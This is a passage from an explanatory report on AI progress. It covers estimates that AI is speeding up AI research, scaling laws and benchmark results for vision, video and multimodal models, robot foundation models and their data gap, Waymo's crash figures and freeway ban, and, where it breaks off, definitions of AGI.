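| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
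|---|---|
| METR's main fit | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other analysis choices, including how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index (Markus Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. It gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

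Results from unreleased models matter because the few public results fit more than one explanation. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the public models alone could support a single jump with Mythos, a new and larger class of Claude model, and no change in speed before or after it. The unreleased models make that reading hard to maintain. They also raised the estimate to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier. It is still possible that there was both a jump and an acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that the scores also fitted a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before.

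METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It thinks other factors unrelated to AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. That percentage is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

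Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help competitors move faster. Anthropic's own estimates were not far from METR's. In August it had said publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. A private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below a factor of two.

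### How much must AI help to double the pace?

Doubling overall progress requires far more than doubling researchers' productivity. Ajeya Cotra (2026) sets out the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment.

Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If each used to contribute half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Improving methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. In the simple model that Cotra uses, the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of each, so tripling it with the same experimental compute takes nine times (3²) as much labour. Her estimates range from four to nine times, depending on the starting assumptions. By the same arithmetic,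 AI that doubles every researcher's productivity makes methods improve about 1.4 times as fast and raises the overall rate of progress by only about 20%.

New methods also become harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, and faster progress makes this happen sooner. Cotra therefore raises her estimate for late 2026 to around ten times, with wide uncertainty. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model sped them up about twelve times on average. This is close to Cotra's figure, but the polls are poor evidence because staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. METR gave the polls little weight.

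If AI does not make Anthropic's researchers roughly ten times as productive, either Cotra's model is wrong or something else caused much of the doubling.

### One speed-up for each company?

Another LessWrong commenter, nostalgebraist (2024), proposes such a cause in a comment on METR's assessment, posted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. Looking at each company's ECI scores separately, nostalgebraist finds that the 2024 break came almost entirely from OpenAI. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast when it introduced reasoning models, and it stayed ahead of the other companies for some time. Anthropic's scores showed no such change that year, but their slope roughly doubled in late 2025, which is visible in the ordinary ECI without any internal models.

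The companies' rates of improvement have each doubled once, at different times. If AI assistance had added a second doubling, the industry's best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, which they aren't. Nostalgebraist suggests that OpenAI's doubling and Anthropic's later one both came from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to AI agents, which were too weak in 2024 to help much.

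Some of METR's findings fit this view. METR also thinks that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025, when the break occurred, and that a slow period before it may have exaggerated the change. The internal models are evidence against a single jump, but they don't count against this view because nostalgebraist expects a lasting change in slope.

Anthropic's loss curve is a better test. Reinforcement learning barely changes pretraining loss, so its late adoption cannot explain why that loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. Something else must have improved, whether the training data, the methods or the size of the runs, and AI may have helped with any of them. But the change in Anthropic's loss is less clear than the change in OpenAI's. The public evidence for a real speed-up at Anthropic is stronger than the evidence for METR's estimate that AI caused four fifths of it.

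## Does the same approach work for images and video?

The third premise of the argument from scaling is that the approach works for kinds of data besides text. It mostly works for images and video. Loss falls with compute along the same kind of curve, and one model can do many visual tasks. But the best models of late 2026 still miscount objects and lose track of lines that people follow easily.

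### How a transformer processes an image

Until 2020, most vision systems relied on convolution, the built-in structure that Sutton acknowledged in "The Bitter Lesson". Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, showed that a plain transformer can do without it after training on enough images. The software first turns the image into a sequence of tokens:

1. It cuts the image into square patches. An image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 256 patches of 14 × 14 pixels.
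2. It writes each patch as a list of 588 numbers, with three colour values for each of the 196 pixels.
3. It multiplies this list by a matrix of learned weights to get a list of the length the transformer uses, and adds information about the patch's position.

The network then computes how much weight each patch should give to the others, just as it does with words.

The first vision transformers learned from labelled images. OpenAI avoided most of the cost of labelling with CLIP, which it described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP learned from 400 million web images that already came with a caption, title or other text. To cover many subjects, OpenAI searched for about 500,000 terms and kept at most 20,000 image-text pairs for each, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

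CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) describes the training step. The program takes N image-text pairs, compares every image with every text, and adjusts both networks so that the lists for the N true pairs become more similar and those for the N² − N false pairs less similar.

Suppose a batch contains photos of a dog, a bus and a bowl of soup, each with a caption. The dog photo has a similarity score of 2 with its own caption and 0 with each of the other two captions. Converted to probabilities, these scores give the right caption e²/(e² + 1 + 1), or about 79%, for a loss of 0.24 nats. CLIP also matches each caption to the three photos. It learns by prediction, as a language model does, but it predicts which text belongs to an image instead of which token comes next.

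A user can sort photos with CLIP by writing a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP then selects the caption most similar to each photo. This method correctly classified about 76% of photos on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. That matched ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015 that was trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photos. Researchers call CLIP's result zero-shot because it was trained on none of those labels. Its accuracy also dropped much less on unfamiliar kinds of photo than that of conventional models with the same ImageNet score.

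Other methods need no text. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each photo, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and trains a network to produce similar lists of numbers for the two copies and different lists for other photos. BYOL and DINO train one network to match another network's output for a different crop of the same photo. Models that predict the image itself, piece by piece, are more like language models, and researchers studied these first when they looked for scaling laws outside text.

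### Do images and video follow scaling laws?

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained transformers to predict images one colour value at a time. A 32 × 32 image becomes 3,072 tokens, each a number from 0 to 255. For video, they first compressed each frame into 256 codes. The loss followed a power law plus a floor:

L = L∞ + (C₀/C)^α

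L∞ is the floor, C is the compute, C₀ is a constant and α determines how quickly the loss approaches the floor.

| Data | Exponent α | Floor (nats per token) | Share of the loss above the floor that ten times the compute removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 images | 0.19 | 3.13 | 35% |
| 16 × 16 images | 0.16 | 2.64 | 31% |
| 32 × 32 images | 0.10 | 2.21 | 21% |
| Video | 0.14 | 0.95 | 28% |
| Mathematics problems harder than those in training | 0.17 | 0.14 | 32% |

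The exponent for language in the same study was only 0.048, but that fit had no floor, so it is not comparable with the image figures. The re-fitted Chinchilla formula includes a floor, and ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss above it. By that measure, loss falls about as fast for text as for the smallest images, and faster than for the 32 × 32 ones.

Higher resolution makes images much harder to learn. Halving the loss above its irreducible minimum takes about 40 times as much compute for 8 × 8 images. For 32 × 32 images, which are still only thumbnail size, it takes about 1,000 times as much.

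When Henighan's team fine-tuned its image models to classify ImageNet photos, the classification loss kept falling with model size even where the prediction loss had almost stopped improving. The last small gains in prediction apparently contained information about what the pictures showed, much as Gwern had argued for text. In mathematics, larger models solved more problems, but on problems harder than those in training, they did no better than smaller models with the same score on the easier ones.

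Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, measured classification error instead of loss. They trained vision transformers with 5 million to 2 billion parameters on up to 3 billion roughly labelled images, and fitted this curve:

E = a(C + d)^−b + c

E is the error rate, and c is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. The constant d accounts for even a trivial model getting some images right. Between these two limits, error followed a power law over more than two orders of magnitude of compute. Increasing the data from 1 billion to 3 billion images still helped the largest models but not the small ones.

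The largest model classified 90.45% of ImageNet photos correctly, and 84.86% when it had only ten labelled examples of each category. Its error was slightly higher than the power law predicted. Zhai and colleagues suggest that the test itself limits how high a model can score. On a version of ImageNet with corrected labels, the model scored 90.8%, barely above its predecessor's 90.7%. On ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed from unusual angles, it scored 70.5%, while an older network that was only three points behind on ImageNet scored 58.7%.

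Vision models also stayed much smaller than language models. Before *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023), the largest vision transformer of the standard design had 4 billion parameters, while the largest language models had more than 100 billion. The paper's vision model had 22 billion, and performance was still improving at that size.

### How multimodal models combine images and text

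A multimodal model handles more than one kind of data. Developers have often built one by joining two separately trained networks, a design called late fusion. An image encoder, often CLIP's, turns the picture into tokens, and a connecting layer converts these into a form the language model can use. *BTS* (2026) describes how the model LLaVA-1.5 places the image tokens before the user's question and then writes its answer one token at a time.

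This saves a great deal of training, but the encoder processes the image without access to the question. It has to produce one set of tokens for any question, and training on captions does little to make it preserve details that captions leave out, such as whether two circles touch or almost touch.

The language model can also ignore the image. *BTS* measures this tendency by deleting the image tokens and running the same model on the question alone. For example, a model trained on many descriptions of bananas may answer "yellow" with or without a picture of a green one. Answering without using the image can also inflate test scores. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that 42.9% of the questions in MMMU, a college-level exam with pictures, do not require the picture.

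In early fusion, the developer trains a single network on images and text from the start. Image patches enter the transformer through one simple layer, with no separate encoder. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models from scratch to compare early and late fusion. At the same compute, both reached about the same loss, and their scaling exponents were almost identical (0.0492 for early fusion and 0.0494 for late fusion). Early fusion needed fewer parameters, trained faster and used less memory.

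These exponents are close to GPT-3's 0.048, and none of the fits has a floor, so the comparison is fair. The rate varied with the data:

| What the early-fusion model had to predict | Exponent for compute | Fall in loss from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Captions of images | 0.061 | 13% |
| Web pages that mix text and images | 0.046 | 10% |
| Text alone | 0.042 | 9% |

However, all the models produced only text. The results show that text prediction still scales when the input includes images, but they don't show that the models would learn to predict images at the same rate.

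Some developers have since adopted early fusion. Alibaba's Qwen team trained its Qwen3.5 models this way on trillions of tokens of text and images, and reported better results than with its earlier specialised vision models. But early fusion does not let a model look at the image again. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) notes that current models generally encode an image once as a fixed sequence of tokens. A model can shift its attention among those tokens as it reasons, so it may still inspect the image carefully, but tests are needed to show whether it does.

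### Why do capable models fail at simple visual tasks?

In 2024, Rahmanzadehgervi's team gave four leading models a test called BlindTest, which asks, for example, whether two circles overlap, how many times two lines cross or which letter in a word is circled. The models averaged 58%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 78%. Guessing would have scored 24%, and the researchers expected people to score 100%. Most models did much better when the shapes were further apart.

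In at least some cases, the encoder kept the necessary details but the language model failed to turn them into a correct answer. The researchers took two small open models and trained a simple classifier on the output of their image encoders. On two of the tasks, the classifier found the right answer at least 99.47% of the time. This check covered only the smallest models and two tasks, so the encoder may still be at fault in other cases.

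Leading models still do poorly on harder tests of this kind:

- *BabyVision* (2026) consists of 388 questions about visual skills that children develop before they can talk.
- Zhang and colleagues built ActiveVision, which has 85 questions that are hard to answer from a description of the picture. In one, the model has to follow a rope through all its crossings.
- *GUI-Primitives* (2026) tests whether a model can point to the right element on a computer screen.
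- Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, collected 2,876 questions that three people had each answered correctly.

| Test | Best model tested | Its score | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BabyVision*, January | Gemini 3 Pro | 49.7% | 94.1% |
| ActiveVision (Zhang and colleagues), July | GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 96.1% |
| *GUI-Primitives*, August | Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.4% | 96.9% |
| HumanSightBench (Su and colleagues), November | GPT-6 Astra | 65.6% in up to three attempts | 100%, by selection |

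These scores do not represent everyday use, because Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably, and Zhang's team designed its questions around a suspected weakness. On *GUI-Primitives*, the people and the models also worked under somewhat different rules. But the remaining questions are easy for people, and some of the skills matter in practice. For example, an agent that clicks the wrong button cannot operate a computer reliably, even if it reasons well.

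Models are strong at some visual skills and weak at others. GPT-6 Astra answered 83% of Su's questions on fine distinctions between images, but only 27.5% of those on counting. Counting is still poor but improving, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 10.7%. Strength in other subjects doesn't reliably predict visual skill either. Claude Fable 5 solved only 3.5% of ActiveVision, though it topped most reasoning and programming rankings when Zhang's team tested it. In early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3% on BabyVision's line-tracing task while most other models scored zero, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*.

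Longer reasoning, which helped greatly with mathematics, does little here. The best models in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) solved at least 99.3% of the types of elementary task at least once in four attempts, but none solved more than 92.4% in all four. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of wrong answers. More reasoning made models considerably more reliable on text and symbols but hardly more reliable on images. If a model misreads an image, longer reasoning cannot correct the mistake unless the model can check its reasoning against the image again.

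Programming tools can partly work around the problem. Agents that wrote and ran their own image-processing code scored between 24.7% and 50.6% on ActiveVision. They did well where a program could reliably find the answer, but often failed to detect when their code gave wrong results on realistic photos.

### Can a video generator solve visual tasks?

A model that generates pictures can do a visual task without putting the answer into words. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's video generator Veo 3 an image as the first frame and an instruction, such as to move a red circle through a maze, and it generated an eight-second video. Veo 3 had not been trained specifically for these tasks. The team studied 62 kinds of task informally and seven quantitatively, using 18,384 videos in all.

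| Task | Veo 3, best of ten attempts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing the edges in a photo (1 is perfect) | 0.77 | 0.90 for a specialised model |
| Separating the objects in a simple photo (1 is perfect) | 0.74 | 0.73 for Nano Banana, Google's image editor |
| Lining up all the animals in a picture | 93% | About chance for Veo 2 |
| Solving a 5 × 5 maze | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |

Google released Veo 2 and Veo 3 about three months apart, so the improvement was fast. But a best-of-ten score makes a model look more reliable than it is. If every maze were equally hard, a model that succeeded on 14% of attempts would solve 78% of the mazes within ten tries. Results also depended on how the prompt was worded. On a task of completing a symmetrical pattern, the best prompt scored 40 to 64 percentage points higher than the worst.

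Some of the ability may come from a language model, which Google's interface uses to rewrite each instruction before Veo receives it. Wiedemer's team thinks this model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. For mazes, symmetry and a navigation task, they checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably find the answer from the image alone.

Later tests were less favourable. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) found that Veo 3 could handle simple spatial layouts but was unreliable with changes of perspective and complex three-dimensional shapes. *Beyond the Last Frame* (2025) gave Veo 3.1 a score of 66% and OpenAI's Sora 2 a score of 70% when it judged only the last frame. Both scored below 30% when it judged the whole video, because many videos reached the right result by invalid steps. Wiedemer's maze scores do not have this problem, since the team checked the whole path.

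By March 2026, researchers were studying the same ability in models that anyone can download. *Video Models Reason Early* (2026) tested two of them on more than 480 mazes and traps, and cites earlier work in which generating more candidate videos improved reliability by 10–20%. *Wan-R1* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to maze videos, with rewards that a program could check. In one case, a model used as the judge instead of a program detected a maze and a figure moving towards the goal, but missed the video's glitches.

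### Does general ability come from vision or through language?

*Visual General Intelligence* (Kataoka, Fukuhara et al., 2026) brings together computer vision researchers who disagree about whether vision alone can lead to general intelligence. Robert Geirhos, who co-wrote the Veo 3 study, thinks that large video generators can do for vision what language models did for text. His main reason is that a network has to learn more about the world to generate a scene than to label one. A network that only labels photos can recognise a cow by the grass around it, but a generator also has to get the cow, the light and the shadows right.

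Yuki Asano also starts from vision but doubts that a larger transformer is enough. Today's models train on a fixed dataset and then stop learning. Asano wants a system that learns continuously from what it sees, as a baby does, and acquires language later to name things and receive instructions. He considers scaling video generators a reasonable bet, though, if visual intelligence is defined more practically.

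Deva Ramanan expects intelligence to draw on several senses at once. He points out that most walking robots move without vision, relying on sensors that measure the position of their limbs. He also thinks that the variety of data matters more than the amount, and that cost is a serious obstacle. OpenAI discontinued Sora, reportedly because generating video was too expensive. If that is typical, video models could reach the limits on inputs sooner than language models.

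The failures on simple perception give some support to the view that today's general ability comes mainly through language. Models do well when a verbal description of the picture is enough to answer the question, and worst on ActiveVision, which Zhang's team designed so that no short description would be enough. Veo 3 is the best evidence against this view, but it is hard to tell how much it learned from video alone because it takes text instructions and a language model rewrites them. A cleaner test would be to train a generator on video without any text and show it each new task through examples, as Brown and colleagues did in GPT-3's prompts.

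## Does it work for robots and driverless cars?

The third premise of the argument from scaling is that one approach works across language, vision and robotics. The evidence for this is weaker for physical movement than for images. Robot models built on language models can follow instructions about objects they have never handled, and in 2026 they began to combine old skills to do new tasks. But they still fail too often to work unsupervised in an unfamiliar home. Driverless cars are much more reliable, though it is unclear how much foundation models contribute to that.

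### From camera image to movement

In one early way of connecting a language model to a robot, the model wrote the plan and other software controlled the movements. *PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023) used an image encoder to place camera images among the words of a language model's prompt. The model, which had up to 562 billion parameters, then wrote a plan in plain English. Smaller programs carried out each step, and the model could revise the plan when it received a new image. Training on robot, image and language tasks together worked better than training on each task separately. But the robot could perform only the few skills the smaller programs already had.

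Google's RT-2 did without those programs. It was the first system to be called a vision-language-action model, which takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, describe how it works:

1. The robot's camera takes a picture, and software adds a question such as "What action should the robot take to pick up the apple?"
2. The model answers with eight numbers, such as 1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217. The first indicates whether the task is finished. The next three set how far the gripper moves in each direction, the three after that how far it turns, and the last how wide it opens.
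3. The robot makes this small movement and takes another picture, and the cycle repeats.

Each number except the first stands for one of 256 equal steps. If the range were 10 cm in either direction, 128 would mean almost no movement, 91 about 3 cm backwards and 241 about 9 cm forwards. The model produces these numbers as tokens, so developers can train it to predict movements the same way they train it to predict text.

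The training movements came from people steering robots by remote control. They recorded more than 130,000 demonstrations with 13 robots over 17 months, according to Lee (2026) in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. Brohan's team mixed these demonstrations with the web images and text from the model's earlier training so that it would not forget what it had already learned.

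The largest version of RT-2 had 55 billion parameters, ran in a data centre and could generate only one to three movements a second. Many later models produce a continuous trajectory rather than separate movements. Physical Intelligence, a startup co-founded by five former Google roboticists, added a smaller network to its first model, π0, to generate the trajectory. This network starts with random numbers and refines them in a few passes into a smooth sequence of arm and gripper positions, up to 50 for each second of movement.

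### What RT-2 learned from the web

Brohan and colleagues compared RT-2 with RT-1, a much smaller model trained on the same robot data but without RT-2's web pretraining. They ran about 6,000 trials in all, including tests with other models.

| Model | Tasks like those in the robot data | Unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and places | Commands absent from the robot data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 (35 million parameters) | 92% | 32% | 17% |
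| RT-2 (55 billion parameters) | 91% | 62% | 60% |

On familiar tasks, the two did equally well. RT-2 did better on tasks that needed knowledge missing from the robot data. For example, it could move a can to a photo of Taylor Swift, although she appeared nowhere in that data.

Size alone does not explain the difference. When Brohan's team trained a 5-billion-parameter version of RT-2 from scratch on robot data, it scored only 9% on unfamiliar objects and places. With web pretraining, a model of the same size scored 44% and a 55-billion-parameter version scored 63%. This is good evidence for the second premise as well as the third, because learning to predict text about images made the model better at controlling a robot, which is a quite different task.

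The web data did not teach the robot new movements, however. RT-2 did poorly at folding towels, wiping with them and grasping objects by the handle. In one test, a smaller version correctly found a pen and pushed it, but the pen rolled off the table; the robot data for that test contained mostly blocks, which don't roll.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

To get more varied movements, researchers began to pool data from different robots. In 2023, the Open X-Embodiment project combined data from 22 kinds of robot at 21 institutions. Models trained on the combined data often did better than models trained on one robot's data alone.

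Physical Intelligence applied the same idea to household work with π0.5, released in April 2025. Only about 400 hours of its training data, or 2.4% of the total according to rayansmalik in *Startups to Join*, came from the kind of mobile robot used in the tests. In an interview summarised in TBPN's *Physical Intelligence's PI05 robot can clean a home it has never seen* (2025), the founders gave success rates of 50% to 80% for tasks in homes the robot had never seen, up from almost zero with earlier methods. They wanted 98% to 99% before selling to consumers. A robot that does ten chores a day would fail about twice a day at an 80% success rate and about once every ten days at 99%.

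A year later, π0.7 showed some ability to recombine what it had learned. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes prompts that can include step-by-step instructions, the desired speed and quality, and a generated picture of how the scene should look after the next step. The company labelled its training data in this way, so it could use slow or clumsy recordings without teaching the model to imitate them when asked for good work.

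In one test, the company asked the robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer. Its researchers later found only two of their own recordings with an air fryer, both of a robot pushing the basket in or setting it down, plus some data from a public collection. The robot completed part of the task with a one-line instruction and did much better when someone talked it through each step. In an early version of the experiment, the success rate rose from 5% to 95% after a researcher spent about half an hour improving the explanation, BusinessGhana reports. The 95% rate therefore depends on a person who knows how to do the task and how to describe it to the model.

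In another test, π0.7 folded T-shirts with two heavy industrial arms, although all its folding data came from a much smaller robot. It succeeded 80% of the time, according to The Decoder. That matched the success rate of human operators who had an average of 375 hours of remote-control experience but were trying the task on those arms for the first time. Because they were controlling the arms remotely, the result does not mean that the robot folds as well as a person does by hand.

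### Robots at work

The best recent results from workplaces come from the developers themselves. Google DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 2.5, which it released in November 2026, on more than 200 tasks. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% relative to an earlier model, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives some examples:

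| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |

These examples improved more than the typical task did. The mug score rose by about 160% in relative terms. Even so, going from never sweeping successfully to succeeding half the time is a large change for one model generation.

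In two Mercedes-Benz factories, a humanoid robot running the model picked metal brackets from bins and put them in containers in the order the production line needed. It succeeded 96% of the time, but Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials or the pace of the line, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). If 96% is the rate for a single part, the robot would fill a ten-part container correctly only about 66% of the time (0.96^10 ≈ 0.66).

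Physical Intelligence's partners have used its models in ordinary businesses. A laundry robot worked without human help 92% of the time, and a warehouse robot packed 165 items an hour, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). The laundry robot needed help for about five minutes in every hour, so one remote worker could help several robots. A robot can therefore be useful in a business long before it is reliable enough to leave alone in a home.

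Developers still adapt robot models to each job. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) announced a service that lets other companies fine-tune its newest models on their own robot data. Developers similarly fine-tuned language models such as BERT for each task before GPT-3 made it possible to specify the task in the prompt.

### Does robot performance follow scaling laws?

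RT-2 improved with model size, but two sizes are too few to fit a scaling law. The clearest study of robot data is *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, by Fanqi Lin and colleagues (2024). They varied the number of places, objects and demonstrations used in training, and tested the robots in new places with new objects. They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials.

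Performance followed a rough power law in both the number of places and the number of objects. Additional demonstrations with the same object or in the same place helped at first but soon made little difference, so varying the places and objects mattered much more than adding demonstrations. Using this finding, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for a robot to succeed about 90% of the time at each of two tasks in new surroundings. But each model learned only one simple task, so the study does not show how much data a general household robot would need.

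Tests of π0.5 also suggest that variety matters. Physical Intelligence trained versions of the model without some of its data and measured how often each followed an instruction correctly:

| Training data | Instructions followed |
|---|---|
| All sources | 86% |
| Without web data | 86% |
| Without data from other types of robot | 74% |
| Without data from many other homes and places | 66% |

The web data made no difference here because the test used familiar kinds of objects. RT-2's results suggest that web data matters more for unfamiliar ones. Removing a source also reduces the total amount of data, so this test separates variety from quantity less cleanly than Lin's.

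In November 2025 the robotics company Generalist reported a scaling law for a much larger general model, trained on 270,000 hours of real handling tasks. It said that the error in predicting movements fell as a power law with the amount of pretraining data. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped benefiting from more data, while those with 7 billion or more kept improving. As with language models, a lower prediction error does not guarantee a particular success rate. A tiny error in the angle of a gripper may be harmless when picking up a towel but ruin an attempt to insert a plug.

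### The data gap

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other purposes, but no comparable record of robot movements exists. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls this a 100,000-year data gap, based on how long a person would need to read a large language model's training text. For example, 15 trillion tokens is about 11 trillion words, which would take about 90,000 years to read without a break at 240 words a minute.

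Reading time is only a loose guide to how much data robots need. Interconnects' *A realistic path to robotic foundation models* instead assumes that a robot model needs a trillion tokens and that a robot records 50 tokens a second. The article estimates that collecting this data would take about 40,000 robot-years, but its own assumptions give 20 billion seconds, which is about 630 robot-years, or 5.6 million hours. Generalist had 270,000 hours, about 5% of that total, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, collecting the rest would take about ten years.

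Neither calculation shows how much data is enough. Two robot readings taken a fiftieth of a second apart are almost identical, so a trillion of them may contain much less information than a trillion tokens of text. But web pretraining already supplies much of the information a robot needs about objects and instructions, so the robot data mainly has to cover movements.

Simulation could provide practice much faster than real time, and it has worked well for teaching robots to walk. It is less reliable for handling objects, because small errors in simulating friction or the way cloth bends can make a learned movement fail on a real robot. Video of people is plentiful, but it does not show how hard a hand presses, and a hand moves differently from a gripper. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that its models could transfer skills from human video to robots once they were large enough,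 which suggests that some of this data may become more useful as models grow.

Goldberg prefers to make robots useful first, using conventional engineering where necessary, and to collect data while they work. A fleet of 1,000 robots working 20 hours a day would produce 5.6 million hours of data in about nine months. Physical Intelligence has also used reinforcement learning to improve its models from their own experience on real tasks. But if Lin's finding holds for larger models, data from a thousand robots that all sort the same brackets would improve a model much less than data from a thousand robots in different homes. Robots are not yet reliable enough to sell for home use.

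### Waymo and driverless cars

Driving is the most mature case of a robot that works among the public. Waymo, a sister company of Google, provides more than half a million driverless rides a week. Its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. According to Waymo's analysis, reported by Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, they had far fewer crashes than comparable human drivers over that distance:

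| Type of crash | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93% fewer |

For every 100 injury crashes that human drivers would have had, Waymo's cars had 18, an 82% reduction. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher quoted by Sataua, cautions that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so results from older miles may not apply to the current system. He also points out that remote staff can help a car in difficulty. Still, a reduction this large over this distance is much stronger evidence of reliability than there is for any household robot.

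Waymo's driverless cars have done worse in some unusual situations. On 5 November 2026, three of them entered a closed construction area on a freeway near San Francisco. In a separate incident, one tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide, which it had offered in five of its operating areas. Waymo had already paused these rides in May after similar incidents and resumed them starting in late July.

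The ban is consistent with the crash figures. Waymo said the recent incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so they would not appear in a count of injury crashes. Waymo also did not open its freeway service to passengers in California until November 2025, and most of its earlier driverless service was on city streets. A low average crash rate on city streets is weak evidence about how safely a car will handle a closed freeway lane.

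### How much of Waymo's success comes from foundation models?

Much of the progress in driverless cars came from work other than foundation models. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, three years before the robot model RT-2. Its cars relied on detailed maps, several kinds of sensor and neural networks trained specifically for driving. Waymo has since added a large shared model, part of which builds on Google's Gemini, to help the cars interpret rare scenes. The published crash rates cover the whole system, so they cannot show how much this model contributed.

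Scaling seems to work for driving. In 2025 Waymo researchers trained transformers on 500,000 hours of driving to predict how nearby road users would move and to plan the car's own path. The loss followed a power law in training compute, as it does for language, and larger models also drove better in simulation. This supports the first premise for data very unlike text, but the models learned from driving data, not the broad data that defines a foundation model.

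Driving also avoids much of the data gap. At an average of 20 miles an hour, 270 million miles is about 13.5 million hours, more than twice the 5.6 million hours in the Interconnects calculation. Those hours all cover one task, done by a few types of vehicle that mostly have to avoid contact with other objects, while a household robot has to do hundreds of tasks and touch almost everything it works with.

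Knowledge from the web should help a car most in rare scenes such as construction closures and police roadblocks. Waymo's cars were still entering closed construction areas in November 2026, after the company had made changes in response to the incidents in May.

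## How can general ability be measured, and how do current models score?

How close current models are to AGI depends on the definition, and the best-known measures give very different answers. One gave GPT-5 a score of 57% in 2025. Another gave GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around the model. Researchers and companies have taken four main approaches:

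| Approach | AGI is a system that | Does it need physical ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | No |
| Cognitive profile | matches a well-educated adult in every major mental ability | No |
| Economic value | outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Unclear |
| Efficient learning | can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person | Not in the tests so far |

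Some definitions are much stricter. One collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires an AI to be better than the smartest people at all human cognitive skills.

### Levels of AGI

A Google DeepMind team that included Shane Legg proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, rate a system by how well it performs and by whether it is narrow or general:

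| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | | Calculator software | Online services where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and Gemini in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
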